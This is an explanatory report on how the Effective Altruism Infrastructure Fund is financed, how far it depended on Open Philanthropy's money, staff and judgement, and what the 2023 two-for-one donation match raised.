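# How the Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund is paid for, and how far it has depended on Open Philanthropy

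## What the fund is and who gives it money

The Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund (EAIF) gives grants to projects that support effective altruism, a movement of people who try to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as they can with their money and careers. Donors pay into the fund, and a few fund managers choose the projects. The fund supports what people in the movement call "meta" work, such as local groups, research into which problems deserve priority, and organisations that raise money for other charities, rather than direct work such as buying malaria nets or campaigning for farmed animals. EA Funds' *Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund* features grants of $93,000 towards the first paid chief executive of Effective Altruism Australia, $5,000 for a fundraising platform in Poland and $6,196.87 for a podcast, *Hear This Idea*. *Marginal Funding at EAIF* (Besceli, 2025),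 written by one of the fund's two managers, reports 40 grants in 2024 worth $1.4 million, an average of about $35,000. More than half of the money went to local groups and to services such as coworking spaces.

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a charity that runs conferences, supports local groups and hosts the movement's online forum, founded EA Funds in 2017. EA Funds runs EAIF and its sister funds, which have covered global health, animal welfare and the long-term future. EAIF was called the EA Meta Fund until August 2020, when it took its present name and kept its scope (Vollmer 2020, *The EA meta fund is now the EA infrastructure fund*). That December, *Giving What We Can & EA Funds now operate independently of CEA* (Dalton and Vollmer 2020) announced that EA Funds had left CEA's management and would answer directly to the board. EA Funds and CEA stayed inside one legal entity,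 which was also named CEA until 2022 and then became Effective Ventures. Effective Ventures later decided to wind down, so its projects needed new legal homes, and EA Funds rejoined CEA in July 2025. In spring 2026 the new director of EA Funds began a search for a full-time head of EAIF (*A brief update on EA Funds, and a recruitment announcement*).

### Three kinds of donor

Ordinary donors give to EAIF through the website of Giving What We Can, an organisation that encourages people to pledge part of their income, usually a tenth, to effective charities. Its *Donation platform* offers about sixty charities and funds and passes the money on to them. Some donors give once, at the end of the year, while others set up a monthly payment and seldom look at it again. CEA designed EA Funds with this second group in mind, so that they could leave the choice of projects to specialists and still know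 roughly what kind of work they were funding.

Large individual gifts often arrive by other routes. A wealthy donor may want to give shares or cryptocurrency, or may need an arrangement that a standard web form cannot handle, and EA Funds is more willing to make such arrangements for larger sums. Donors can also give through the American site Every.org, whose page for the fund, *EA Infrastructure Fund*, directs British and Dutch donors back to Giving What We Can for tax reasons. EA Funds publishes no threshold for a large gift. The closest guide is Effective Ventures' *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 30 June 2025* (2025), which includes a target for EA Funds to seek more "mid-tier" donors, who give between $1,000 and $50,000 a year. When tracing the fund's income, the route matters more than the size because it determines whether a gift appears in the public figures.

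Institutional grants come from foundations. EA Funds' *Institutional Funding* names Open Philanthropy, which took the name Coefficient Giving in late 2025, as the largest institutional donor. The foundation employs its own grantmakers, but it also funds others to choose projects through regranting, in which a foundation gives a fund a lump sum and the fund decides how to divide it among projects. EA Funds lists several reasons an institution might do this: its own staff may lack the time, EAIF's managers may know the field better or find projects the institution would miss, and it may want more than one funder making decisions in a field. Some grants are as small as $5,000, so leaving them to the fund saves time for the foundation's staff.

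Open Philanthropy lists one grant of $4,929,000, titled "Infrastructure Fund Regranting". This is far more than most individuals can give, and more than three times what EAIF granted in all of 2024.

In 2023 Open Philanthropy offered to match donations to EAIF, adding two dollars for every dollar that others gave, up to a cap. *EA Funds organisational update* gives the terms. Until the match reached that cap, more giving by small donors would also increase the amount Open Philanthropy paid.

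### Money for grants and money for running the fund

EA Funds also needs money to pay the people who read applications, check that each grant is legal and send money to recipients in many countries. It keeps these operating costs separate from the money it gives away. Dalton and Vollmer reported that in 2020 EA Funds had two full-time staff, cost $190,000 to run and made grants worth $6.9 million. The operating cost was therefore under 3 per cent of the grants, though the full cost may have been higher because CEA also provided operational help.

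The accounts of Effective Ventures' British charity show this separation. At the end of June 2025, the charity held £3.96 million for grants by EA Funds, while its separate fund for EA Funds' operations had a deficit of £141,442. Effective Ventures recorded that CEA would cover the deficit in the following financial year, and the charity did not use the grant money to cover it.

A funder can therefore pay for the fund's operations without paying for its grants. By April 2025, Open Philanthropy was paying towards operations, including staff, but giving nothing for grants to projects, according to *EA Funds and CEA are merging* (calebp, Robinson and Howie, 2025), a joint announcement by the head of EA Funds and two leaders of CEA. Any claim about the fund's dependence on Open Philanthropy has to specify which of these two budgets it concerns.

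EA Funds treats every donation to EAIF's grantmaking as restricted to EAIF, and a charity must spend a restricted gift on the purpose the donor gave it for. The managers of the animal welfare fund therefore cannot draw on this money, and CEA cannot use it for conferences or salaries. calebp and colleagues promised that this would apply to gifts made before the merger as well as after it, and that EA Funds would not make grants towards CEA's operating costs. Donors can choose to give towards the running costs of EA Funds, and since the merger that money has gone to the part of CEA's budget that covers them.

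The promise matters more now that the fund and CEA are part of the same organisation and both fund groups, CEA through its Community Building Grants for national and city groups. *A brief update on EA Funds, and a recruitment announcement* sets out a plan for the new head of EAIF to oversee both programmes, with the money for each still coming from separate sources.

When a donor restricts a gift to a particular purpose, that restriction can still apply after the fund closes. EA Funds faced this situation in 2026, when the managers of the Long-Term Future Fund, EAIF's sister fund for reducing catastrophic risks, stepped down and closed it. *Closing the LTFF* describes their duty to past donors as doing the most good with the remaining balance within the fund's scope. None of that balance went to EAIF. The managers planned to direct about three-quarters of it themselves, mainly through a funding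 round run by another organisation, and to use the rest to start a successor fund.

A donor who restricts a gift still cannot control how other donors respond. Suppose a foundation wants EAIF to have $3 million and will top up whatever individuals give. If individuals give an extra $100,000, the foundation gives $100,000 less, and the fund ends the year with the same amount. Economists call money fungible when one source can replace another in this way. Every dollar is still spent as its donor required, but the individuals have in effect funded whatever the foundation does with the $100,000 it kept. If the foundation instead matches donations, extra gifts from individuals increase what it gives, provided that it would not have given the matching money anyway.

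### What the public dashboard counts

EA Funds' *Overview*, published on its website, has one chart for donations, one for the number of people who gave at least once in each month, and one for the grants paid out by each fund. The donations chart is an incomplete guide to EAIF's income because it covers only individual giving through Giving What We Can's platform. Its caption states that it "includes donations to the four principal EA Funds", but it leaves out institutional grants and the large individual gifts that come in by other routes, and it may also miss gifts of shares or cryptocurrency.

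The chart would leave out Open Philanthropy's $4.9 million for regranting but include a $20 donation from a student. A reader who relied on it would think that small donors provide most of EAIF's money, and would greatly underestimate the fund's income in any year with a big institutional grant.

The trend can mislead too. By late 2023 the chart showed individual donations falling, yet EAIF's grants had grown strongly in 2021 and 2022. The fund could have been spending savings or receiving money that the chart did not show. EA Funds confirmed that the chart left out institutional money, and at that time it had no public dashboard that covered everything.

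Comparing donations with grants is a sensible check, but the grant figures have sometimes been incomplete because EA Funds was slow to enter grants in its public database. In December 2023 the database still showed $4.8 million in 2022 grants from the Global Health and Development Fund, which EA Funds later corrected to about $11 million. According to the note beside the payout chart, the data for 2024 may be incomplete.

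Other published figures fill some of the gap, though few of them isolate EAIF. Dalton and Vollmer put donations to the four funds in 2020 at $6.5 million, a rise of 45 per cent, which implies about $4.5 million in the earlier period. Effective Ventures' British accounts record income for EA Funds' grantmaking of £4.27 million in the year to June 2024 and £1.67 million in the year to June 2025. That drop does not show that support for EAIF collapsed, because the figures combine all four funds and exclude donations made through Effective Ventures' separate American charity. A few large gifts to another fund, or a shift of donations from Britain to the United States, could produce the same fall.

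Less information is available about the donors. The dashboard's monthly count does not separate EAIF's donors from those of its sister funds. A survey that Dalton and Vollmer reported in 2020, with 504 responses, gives one hint of how they felt. Satisfaction with grantmaking was 7.3 out of 10 for EAIF, the lowest of the four funds, against 8.2 for both global health and animal welfare. The gap is not enormous, and the survey came before the years of heavy institutional funding. But it is consistent with a difficulty that EA Funds acknowledges on EAIF's own page, which is that some donors would rather their money helped others directly, "with as little ambiguity as possible". Because EAIF pays for things like podcasts and chief executives, these donors would have to trust a longer chain of reasoning about how their money helps.

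### Why Giving What We Can does not recommend EAIF

Giving What We Can, whose website carries most of EAIF's small donations, used to recommend the fund but no longer does. Its *Best Charities* list includes EA Funds' Animal Welfare Fund but not EAIF. The reason is less damning than the omission might suggest.

Giving What We Can's researchers assess charity evaluators and grantmakers rather than individual charities, and recommend what the reliable ones have picked. Giving What We Can used to recommend EAIF because EA Funds as a whole had a reputation as a grantmaker focused on impact. In 2023 it began formal investigations and tightened the rule, so that a fund now qualifies only if the researchers have looked into its managers' work in that area. They looked at EA Funds' grantmaking on animal welfare and catastrophic risks. Giving What We Can's *Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund*,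 in a version from June 2026, said they had "yet to look into its grantmaking in other areas", including EAIF's. Donors could still give to EAIF through Giving What We Can's platform.

The organisation has applied the same rule elsewhere. When EA Funds replaced the Long-Term Future Fund with a new fund for AI risks, Giving What We Can declined to carry the old evaluation over because the new fund had a different team and an altered scope (*Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*). Giving What We Can also has little outside research on which to base a verdict about EAIF. Moore (2026), in *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026*, a memo from inside Giving What We Can, found that the charity Founders Pledge was the only impact-focused evaluator that covered meta charities. The missing recommendation is therefore not evidence that EAIF chooses its grants either well or badly, though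 the question has now been open for three years.

Whatever the reason, being left off the recommended list probably reduces EAIF's income, because it is the list the fund's small donors are most likely to consult. Donors who want guidance see that list first and find EAIF only if they look further, under "other supported programs". Donors who would rather not choose can split their money across Giving What We Can's three pooled funds, for global health, animals and catastrophic risks, none of which covers EAIF's kind of work. Yet Giving What We Can also says on EAIF's page that the fund ran short of money in 2025, and that more donations would let it keep supporting projects without raising its funding bar, the quality a project must reach to win a grant. EAIF's funding gap is the amount by which its expected income falls short of what it could grant to projects above that bar.

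## In what ways the fund depended on Open Philanthropy

A fund can depend on a donor in at least four ways, and by mid-2023 EAIF depended on Open Philanthropy to some degree in all of them. The donor may supply most of the money that the fund grants, so that few projects would be funded if it withdrew. It may pay the fund's operating costs, without which the fund could not process grants. The two organisations may share people, so that someone who chooses projects for the fund also reports to a manager at the donor. And the fund's managers may share the donor's judgement of what deserves money, because they defer to it or because they think alike. The evidence about money and people is fairly good, but there is much less about judgement.

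### Share of income

Open Philanthropy provided 84 per cent of EAIF's funding in 2022 and 40 per cent of the Long-Term Future Fund's (LTFF), according to Linch (2023). That post is an appeal for donations by Linch Zhang, a manager of the LTFF, and Caleb Parikh, the head of EA Funds. In *EA Funds organisational update*, from August 2023, Parikh pointed out that most of the LTFF's funding had come from sources other than Open Philanthropy, but he made no such claim for EAIF.

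Even that sixth may have been fungible. Open Philanthropy was then giving fixed grants, and Linch acknowledged that it could reduce them as other donations rose.

The grants are public. Open Philanthropy recommends them, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, usually pays for them. From October 2021 to May 2023, they totaled $20.3 million for the two funds and for running EA Funds.

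| Award date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| October 2021 | $500,000 | Regranting by EAIF alone |
| February 2022 | $7,783,000 | Regranting by EAIF and the LTFF, over two years |
| August 2022 | $573,000 | Operating costs of EA Funds |
| September 2022 | $4,929,000 | Regranting by EAIF alone |
| February 2023 | $3,150,000 | $150,000 for operating costs, the rest for regranting by both funds |
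| May 2023 | $3,370,000 | Operating costs and regranting by both funds |

Only two of these entries name EAIF alone, the $500,000 in Good Ventures' *Grants Database* and the $4,929,000 that Open Philanthropy recommended the following year. They total $5.4 million, little more than a quarter of the overall total. The largest entry, in Good Ventures' *Effective Altruism Funds — Regranting Support*, combines two grants for both funds and does not show how much was for each fund. Good Ventures lists the operating money separately for February 2023, but not in *Effective Altruism Funds — Regranting and Operations Support (May 2023)*. The total EAIF received therefore cannot be calculated from these entries.

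The date of the 2022 operating grant is slightly uncertain. Good Ventures lists it under August, and Open Philanthropy gives the same sum of $573,000. But the page for Open Philanthropy's 2025 operating grant refers to "November 2022 support", which could be a mistake, a payment date or a different grant.

The 84 and 40 per cent figures should also be treated with caution because they do not match reported spending. Linch put 2022 payouts at $13 million for EAIF and $12 million for the LTFF. At those shares, Open Philanthropy would have provided $10.9 million and $4.8 million, or $15.7 million in total. The regranting grants it awarded that year total $12.7 million, which is $3 million less. The gap grows to almost $7 million if half of the two-year grant is counted towards 2023.

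There are a few possible explanations, none of them confirmed. The shares may be of money received in 2022, while the payouts also drew on savings from earlier years. Some money may have arrived in a different year than Open Philanthropy awarded it. The payout figures may also be too high or measure something slightly different. In the discussion under *EA Funds organisational update*, Linch put the LTFF's 2022 grants at about $10 million and thought EAIF's were similar. If each fund paid out $10 million, the two shares imply $12.4 million from Open Philanthropy, which is close to the listed total, though this could be a coincidence.

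The grants still put rough limits on Open Philanthropy's share of EAIF's payouts. If EAIF paid out $13 million and spent the whole $4.9 million grant that year, that grant alone covered 38 per cent. If EAIF had also received and spent all of the February 2022 money, the share would have been 98 per cent. The reported 84 per cent is therefore plausible, but the grant list is not enough to confirm it.

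### Operating costs

In the year to August 2023, Open Philanthropy "covered our entire operations budget", Parikh wrote in *EA Funds organisational update*. Parikh put the cost at about $700,000 a year for all four funds. The August 2022 grant and the operating part of the February 2023 grant total $723,000, which is close to Parikh's estimate.

Most of this money paid for the work of the two funds that Open Philanthropy supported, because the global health and animal welfare funds were simpler to run. Between 60 and 80 per cent went to the operations team at Effective Ventures. The rest covered contractors, fund managers and the salary of Parikh, the only full-time employee, who earned about $100,000 plus benefits. Fund managers charged $60 an hour, though many worked for nothing.

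The arrangement benefited small donors because Open Philanthropy paid for operations, so EA Funds could pass public donations on to grantees in full. Linch estimated that if donors had to cover operations instead, 94 to 97 per cent of their money would go to grants.

EA Funds had no replacement ready for its operating money. When a reader asked in August 2023 where it would come from after the planned separation, Parikh was unsure and suggested a separate fundraiser, a charge on each fund or a few private donors. Operations cost about 2 per cent of the $35 million that EA Funds paid out, or roughly $700,000, and Parikh expected much of that cost to fall if the funds made fewer grants. Raising this sum would be hard for an organisation with one full-time employee, but probably much easier than replacing most of EAIF's grant budget.

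### Shared people

Max Daniel joined EAIF in March 2021 and became its chair in the middle of that year. In November 2022 Daniel took a job at Open Philanthropy, on the team that funds the growth of the effective altruism community from a longtermist perspective, which gives great weight to the distant future. Daniel held both positions until stepping down from EAIF on 2 August 2023. Asya Bergal, the LTFF's chair, had worked on the same team since April 2021.

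Claire Zabel supervised both of them at Open Philanthropy. By early 2023, while supervising EAIF's chair there, she was also a trustee of Effective Ventures' British charity, which housed the fund. As a trustee, she met Parikh regularly to advise on EA Funds' daily business and strategy. Open Philanthropy's *Centre for Effective Altruism — Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund* lists Zabel as the grant investigator for the $500,000 that EAIF received in 2021.

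These overlaps gave Open Philanthropy several ways to influence the fund, but they do not show that it used them to control grants. In *EA Funds organisational update*, Parikh said that Open Philanthropy's grants came with "minimal restrictions" and that, as an organisation, it had limited visibility into EA Funds' work. Staff who held both jobs worked for the funds as volunteers. Yet Parikh added that Daniel and Bergal themselves could see much of what the funds did. Open Philanthropy's limited visibility as an organisation is less reassuring if they could discuss the funds' work freely with their colleagues there, and Parikh described no rule on what they could pass on.

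Open Philanthropy awarded EAIF its large 2022 grants before Daniel joined the foundation, so Daniel's second job cannot explain them. The dual role at EAIF lasted about nine months. The one at the LTFF lasted more than two years, although Open Philanthropy provided a much smaller share of that fund's money. A shortage of candidates may explain some of the overlap, since Parikh had found it hard to hire fund managers and understood that Open Philanthropy had the same trouble.

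The funds also influenced Open Philanthropy. Working on the LTFF led Bergal to push colleagues there to make grants faster and to look into some areas sooner, according to *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* (abergal, 2023).

### Shared judgement

Two funders can reach the same decision because one follows the other, or because both have looked at a project and agree. These cases look the same from the outside, so shared judgement is the hardest kind of dependence to test.

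The clearest sign that EAIF relied on Open Philanthropy's standards is how it set its spending target. In 2023 it aimed to grant $800,000 a month, about a quarter less than the $1.1 million a month that its reported 2022 payouts imply. Linch explained that EA Funds reached this figure by taking EAIF's past rate of spending and estimating how much of it had gone to projects above Open Philanthropy's own funding bar for community building. Open Philanthropy's input was brief, and Linch had not checked whether the foundation agreed with the result. Even so, the size of the funding gap that EAIF was asking the public to fill depended on its main donor's standards.

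The LTFF set its target of $1 million a month differently. Bergal estimated a funding bar for the fund from the money available across the field and the projects that still needed it. Bergal also worked at Open Philanthropy, so the estimate was hardly independent of it.

Some of the deference came from the funds' own managers. Parikh recalled in *EA Funds organisational update* that, in several conversations, fund managers had wanted to give Open Philanthropy's views more weight than Parikh thought necessary. The Open Philanthropy grantmaker who evaluated EA Funds also thought they gave those views too much weight. Managers may defer without being told to, because they are trying to guess what their donor would want or because they reasonably think its full-time staff know more than they do.

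Lack of time could also lead fund managers to rely on Open Philanthropy's evaluations. LTFF managers generally worked between three and ten hours a week on the fund. Rebecca Kagan, a former manager, replied to abergal that judging a new organisation with a large budget took particularly long, and that the fund was then more likely to rely on Open Philanthropy's evaluation. Kagan was describing the LTFF, but EAIF also had part-time managers and received about as many applications, roughly 1,000 a year.

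There is some evidence of independence. Zabel wrote in *EA Funds organisational update* that the two funds had supported projects that Open Philanthropy had not encountered itself but often thought valuable. Linch said that Open Philanthropy would not have funded some of the funds' grants, but did not identify which. The same appeal described a "substantial overlap" between the two organisations' worldviews and reported that people at EA Funds disagreed about how hard to try to move away from Open Philanthropy's perspective.

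A better test would compare how the two funders judged the same applicants. EA Funds planned a related comparison in 2023, when it was working with outside investigators to assess old grants, partly to learn how their impact compared with that of Open Philanthropy's grants. That could show whether EAIF chose well, but not necessarily whether its managers judged independently.

If EAIF uses the same bar as Open Philanthropy, a project the foundation has rejected gains little by applying to the fund. People may also hesitate to criticise Open Philanthropy in public if they expect its opinion of them to affect their chances of getting funded by either. Linch and Parikh gave this as one of their reasons for wanting a more independent EA Funds.

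### The complaint that the money went to friends

Some donors saw the closeness of the two organisations as a sign of favouritism. In the discussion of the August 2023 announcement, a longtime donor wrote that EAIF and the LTFF had come to look like "a slush fund for OPP/EVF to dole out to their friends" (OPP is Open Philanthropy and EVF is Effective Ventures). The donor later added that this impression might be out of date, or unfair to the LTFF, but still thought EA Funds' animal welfare and global health funds offered better value.

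When staff asked for examples, the donor criticised two kinds of grant. The first paid the organisers of university and city groups. The donor thought volunteers could do this work just as well, and that paying students to run a club made the movement look self-serving. The second funded research on pandemics, a field in which the donor had some experience. The donor argued that funders in the movement tended to choose pandemic researchers who shared its values over the leading experts. The donor also said that EA Funds lacked a proper system for preventing conflicts of interest.

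Staff pressed the donor to name particular grants and pointed to EAIF's public list. The donor offered to talk privately but did not want to argue about individual LTFF grants in public. One staff member, who did not work on EAIF, replied that student organisers were mostly too young and too little known to be the grantmakers' friends, and that paying them could be worthwhile if their groups produced future donors or staff for good organisations. Another reply noted that EAIF no longer funded university groups. It conceded that paying organisers might do some reputational harm but argued that groups with paid organisers tended to have more measurable impact. It also acknowledged that groups that were already stronger might be more likely to get paid organisers.

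That reply cited surveys by Open Philanthropy and by Rethink Priorities, a think tank, as evidence that groups work. The surveys may well be right, but neither source is much of an outside check for a sceptical donor. Open Philanthropy was the donor whose influence was in question, and two of the EAIF managers whom Linch listed worked at Rethink Priorities.

The donor named no grant that a manager had made to a friend, so the accusation remains unproven. Kagan, who had done the job, gave a more informative account in the reply to abergal, saying that LTFF managers relied heavily on personal networks and on other people's impressions of applicants, which made people they already knew much more likely to get money. Busy managers could produce this pattern without meaning to favour anyone. Outsiders would also have difficulty checking for it, because 11 per cent of the funding the LTFF recommended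 between January 2022 and April 2023 went to grants it did not report publicly.

Kagan had left the LTFF for lack of time, and stayed away partly because of doubts about a system that "moved money primarily within existing social circles" with little supervision. Kagan welcomed the plan for more independence from Open Philanthropy, but also wanted full-time managers, more support for them and recruitment from a wider pool, none of which a change of donor would provide by itself.

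## The 2023 separation and the two-for-one match

Parikh announced the plan for more independence in *EA Funds organisational update* on 2 August 2023. Open Philanthropy staff had proposed it earlier that year and worked out the details with Parikh. Both sides had become keener on a visibly independent fund since November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed and the large grantmaker it funded, the FTX Future Fund, shut down. The closure left Open Philanthropy as the main funder of many of the movement's projects.

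### What changed, and why

Daniel stepped down as EAIF's chair the same day, and Bergal planned to leave the LTFF's chair in October. Parikh said EA Funds was unlikely to again let anyone chair a fund while working at Open Philanthropy, but did not firmly commit to this. The restriction applied only to chairs, so an ordinary fund manager could still work for both. Parikh stopped meeting Zabel for advice and arranged to meet a trustee of Effective Ventures who did not work at Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy replaced its fixed grants to the two funds with a donation match.

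Most of Parikh's reasons concerned the problems of having one dominant funder. Small and medium-sized projects would rely less on Open Philanthropy, and people would feel freer to disagree with it. EA Funds could pay for work that Open Philanthropy thought less promising, and its managers would feel less beholden to their donor. Each organisation would also be less exposed to damage to the other's reputation.

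Zabel, who wrote a section of the announcement for Open Philanthropy, wanted the funds to depend less on the foundation's opinion of them. The match would give them time to find other supporters and add weight to the judgement of outsiders who had examined the funds and thought them worth supporting. Zabel warned readers not to take the match as a strong endorsement. Open Philanthropy was trying to support other grantmakers who might notice what it had missed, while keeping its money for the projects it thought best.

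That second aim also suggests that Open Philanthropy may have come to think less of the funds. In the discussion under a later appeal, a reader pointed out that the foundation had recently raised its bar for longtermist grants, so that about half of its earlier ones would no longer qualify. Perhaps the two funds no longer qualified either, and the match was a parting gift. Parikh had taken the opposite view, that the foundation's past grants and its offer to match donations suggested it valued the funds more than its other options. Neither had direct evidence. Zabel's account fits both views, since a foundation can want a fund to be independent and also be less keen to pay for it.

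Another reader asked how EA Funds would achieve the first benefit on Parikh's list, a wider range of perspectives among funders. Parikh replied that there were no explicit plans to widen the perspectives in grantmaking. EA Funds would not deliberately move away from Open Philanthropy's views, Parikh said, though it would probably decide some similar applications differently. Parikh added that its managers already disagreed on some matters, such as which kinds of AI safety research were promising, and that hiring would take the mix of views into account but give more weight to skill. The reader thought it was therefore slightly misleading to list diversity first. Parikh accepted the criticism, withdrew the statement that diversity was not an explicit aim, and promised a fuller answer later.

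The reader had a point, because a fund can lose its main donor and keep the same managers with the same opinions. Linch wrote in a footnote to the later appeal that the change would probably not shift the funds' worldview much, but would make them a bit less likely to share Open Philanthropy's mistakes. That is a benefit, but a smaller one than the announcement implied.

Parikh acknowledged that EA Funds would have to spend far more time raising money. For years, it had spent perhaps a hundred times as long assessing grants as it had fundraising. Parikh also warned that the two funds would probably have to reject good applications, including some that would meet other funders' standards, and that new chairs would be hard to find.

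Some of this came true. In a comment on the *EA Meta Funding Landscape Report*, an EA Funds employee later wrote that staff were spending substantially more time on fundraising, and that EAIF in particular had at times been understaffed. According to Harri Besceli's *Brief updates on EAIF*, Parikh became EAIF's interim chair and still held the post well into 2024.

### The terms and the sums

For six months, until the end of January 2024, Open Philanthropy would add $2 for every $1 that other donors gave to either fund, up to $3.5 million per fund. If other donors gave EAIF $1.75 million, it would receive the full match, for a total of $5.25 million. Two-thirds of that would still come from Open Philanthropy, compared with 84 per cent of EAIF's funding in 2022, but EAIF could now get the foundation's money only if it persuaded others to give first.

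Open Philanthropy would not match gifts from very large funders, meaning anyone who gave the two funds more than $5 million a year combined, or who seemed to give more than $20 million a year to effective altruism, longtermism and the reduction of existential risk. Zabel explained that matching such gifts could make the funds more dependent on the field's existing major donors, when the purpose was to reduce that dependence.

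To have donations matched automatically, the funds also had to keep operating broadly as they had in the past. This condition fits poorly with the aim of letting EA Funds try things that Open Philanthropy found less promising. Open Philanthropy made no commitment beyond the six months, though it left open the possibility of another match, perhaps at a lower rate.

EAIF's target of $800,000 a month came to $4.8 million over the six months. This was close to the rate in 2022, when EAIF received $10 million in donations, according to EA Funds. (EAIF paid out more than that in 2022, which probably explains much of the mismatch between Open Philanthropy's reported share and EAIF's spending.) Based on donations over the previous few months, Parikh expected only about $67,000 a month from the public. The match would raise this to about $200,000, leaving EAIF $600,000 short each month, or $3.6 million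 over the six months.

With the match, each extra dollar donated would give the fund three dollars, so donors could close the gap by giving another $1.2 million over the six months. Public donations would have to quadruple, from the expected $67,000 a month to $267,000.

At the end of August, Linch published a follow-up appeal for about $1.7 million for EAIF. Most of the increase came from including the $400,000 that EAIF already expected, whereas the announcement had given only the extra donations it needed. Linch also added $200,000 as the "fair share" of operating costs that EAIF's donors should pay over six months. Open Philanthropy had been covering those costs.

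| EAIF's needs over six months | Announcement | Follow-up appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Grants | $4.8 million | $4.8 million |
| Operating costs | not included | $0.2 million |
| Expected donations | $0.4 million | $0.4 million |
| Expected donations with the match | $1.2 million | $1.2 million |
| Shortfall | $3.6 million | $3.8 million |
| Extra donations needed | $1.2 million | $1.3 million |
| All donations needed | $1.6 million | $1.7 million |

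The appeal stressed that the funds needed money soon. In the discussion below it, Parikh estimated, mostly from gut impression, that $100 given immediately would be as useful to the funds as $140 in three months, or $350 in six months, when the match would have ended. One reader doubted the three-month figure because many grants were stipends lasting six months or a year, so the funds could pay half at the start and the rest when more money arrived.

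### What happened to a donated dollar

Linch argued that the match made donations less fungible because it committed Open Philanthropy to giving more when others gave. With fixed grants, Open Philanthropy could offset a gift by cutting its next grant.

| Open Philanthropy's response to a $1 gift | Change in EAIF's money | Change in money for Open Philanthropy's other grants |
|---|---|---|
| Cuts its fixed grant by $1 | $0 | +$1 |
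| Leaves its fixed grant unchanged | +$1 | $0 |
| Matches the gift two for one | +$3 | −$2 |

In each case, the donor's dollar adds only one dollar to the total available for grants. Zabel said in *EA Funds organisational update* that Open Philanthropy would otherwise probably have used the matching money for other grants in its longtermist portfolio. The match therefore let donors move Open Philanthropy's money from one set of projects to another.

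The value of the match depends on how good Open Philanthropy's other grants were. In Linch's first example, a dollar in Open Philanthropy's hands did 90 per cent as much good as a dollar in the fund's, and the match made a donation 1.2 times as valuable. In his second, it did only 10 per cent as much good, and the donation became 2.8 times as valuable. In general, if Open Philanthropy's dollar is worth *r* times the fund's, a matched dollar is worth 3 − 2*r* times an unmatched one. The match therefore added nothing for a donor who thought the two equally good, and a donor who thought Open Philanthropy's other grants were more than one and a half times as good would have done better not to give.

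If other donors were going to reach a fund's matching cap by the deadline anyway, one more gift would add no matching money. This was a real possibility for the LTFF as its match filled up. EAIF's match stayed well below the cap, so an extra dollar to EAIF brought in two more.

Donation matches are controversial in effective altruism because they can make donors think their gifts achieve more than they do. In a later debate, a member of the LTFF's team defended this match as a way of agreeing in advance how to split the cost. Without such an agreement, donors might hold back, expecting Open Philanthropy to pay. The match also forced the LTFF to raise money elsewhere, and Open Philanthropy had not wanted to give it a large sum without conditions.

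The same person recalled that Open Philanthropy's earlier money for the LTFF had often been for particular grants or kinds of grant that the foundation liked. This is hard to reconcile with Parikh's statement that its grants came with minimal restrictions, unless the two were describing different grants. Another participant would have preferred a final grant of a fixed size, which would have spared donors from weighing the funds against Open Philanthropy's other projects.

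### What the match raised

By 13 September 2023, EAIF had raised about $500,000, counting money in the bank and what Linch considered extremely credible promises. With the match, this came to $1.5 million, enough to grant about $250,000 a month. The LTFF had raised $1.1 million. Linch thought neither fund would be "very funding constrained" for the next six months, although EAIF was still $550,000 a month below its target.

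A month later EAIF still had only about $1.5 million in reserve or promised. *What do Marginal Grants at EAIF Look Like?* (Linch, 2023) described invented grants, based on real ones, to show donors what more money would buy. With about $1 million for six months, EAIF might pay a national coordinator in Colombia $12,000 or give a student magazine $9,000. It would need about $5 million before it funded a $15,000 shared workspace in a European city, or $170,000 to start a fundraising organisation in Singapore.

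The gap between the funds widened in the autumn. On 21 December, Linch reported that donors had filled the LTFF's match, while EAIF had drawn only $1.3 million of its $3.5 million and would probably not reach the limit. Linch suggested that donors who were fairly indifferent between the two should choose EAIF. By 2 January 2024, EAIF had drawn about $1.5 million, according to an update to *EA Infrastructure Fund's Plan to Focus on Principles-First EA* (Linch, calebp and Barnes, 2023).

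EA Funds does not appear to have published an exact figure for the end of January. The nearest is in EAIF's next grant report, *March 2024* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024), which EA Funds published that May. Individuals had given about $1.2 million since the end of August, and Open Philanthropy had matched about $1 million of it. At two-for-one, EAIF therefore received roughly $2 million of the $3.5 million Open Philanthropy had offered, or slightly more if this count leaves out matched gifts from August. EAIF was trying to rely less on Open Philanthropy, but still got about 63 per cent of its $3.2 million in new money from it.

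EAIF spent less than even this reduced income. Zhang and colleagues reported that it paid out $1.39 million between mid-June 2023 and the end of March 2024, which is about $146,000 a month and less than a fifth of its target. It had approved about $311,000 more and held about $2.3 million in reserve. Lack of money probably limited its grants in the early autumn, but it cannot fully explain such low spending by the spring. Harri recalled that only Parikh and Tom Barnes were working at EAIF in February 2024, so lack of staff was probably part of the reason.

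In December 2023, while the match was still running, Open Philanthropy recommended two more grants to EA Funds, totaling $5,026,513. According to Good Ventures' *Effective Altruism Funds — Regranting and Operations Support (December 2023)* (2023), they were for operating expenses and regranting through EAIF and the LTFF. Neither Good Ventures nor Open Philanthropy mentions the match when describing the grants.

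The amount still suggests, but does not prove, that these grants paid for most of the match. The LTFF's full match of $3.5 million and the $1.3 million to $1.5 million that EAIF had drawn around the new year add up to between $4.8 million and $5 million, which would leave between about $27,000 and $227,000 for operating costs. EAIF's match eventually reached $2 million, bringing the total to $5.5 million. If the grants did pay for most of the match, Open Philanthropy must have paid some of the matching money separately.

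### Why EAIF drew less than the LTFF

Much of the difference between EAIF's and the LTFF's fundraising existed before the match began. Parikh had expected the public to give EAIF $67,000 a month and the LTFF $120,000, a ratio of 56 per cent. EAIF ended with about $1 million in matched donations, 57 per cent of the LTFF's $1.75 million. This comparison favours EAIF because it leaves out whatever the LTFF raised above the cap.

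Donors also had more trouble understanding what EAIF was for. Linch and colleagues conceded in December 2023 that its focus had been "somewhat scattershot". It had paid for local effective altruism groups and podcasts, but also for AI safety retreats, rationality meetups and early-stage global health projects. Even as head of EA Funds, Parikh found it hard to judge the fund's performance, and expected it to be harder for small donors, who had less time to investigate. A large foundation can assign someone to study a fund's grants, so these problems mattered more once EAIF had to appeal to the public.

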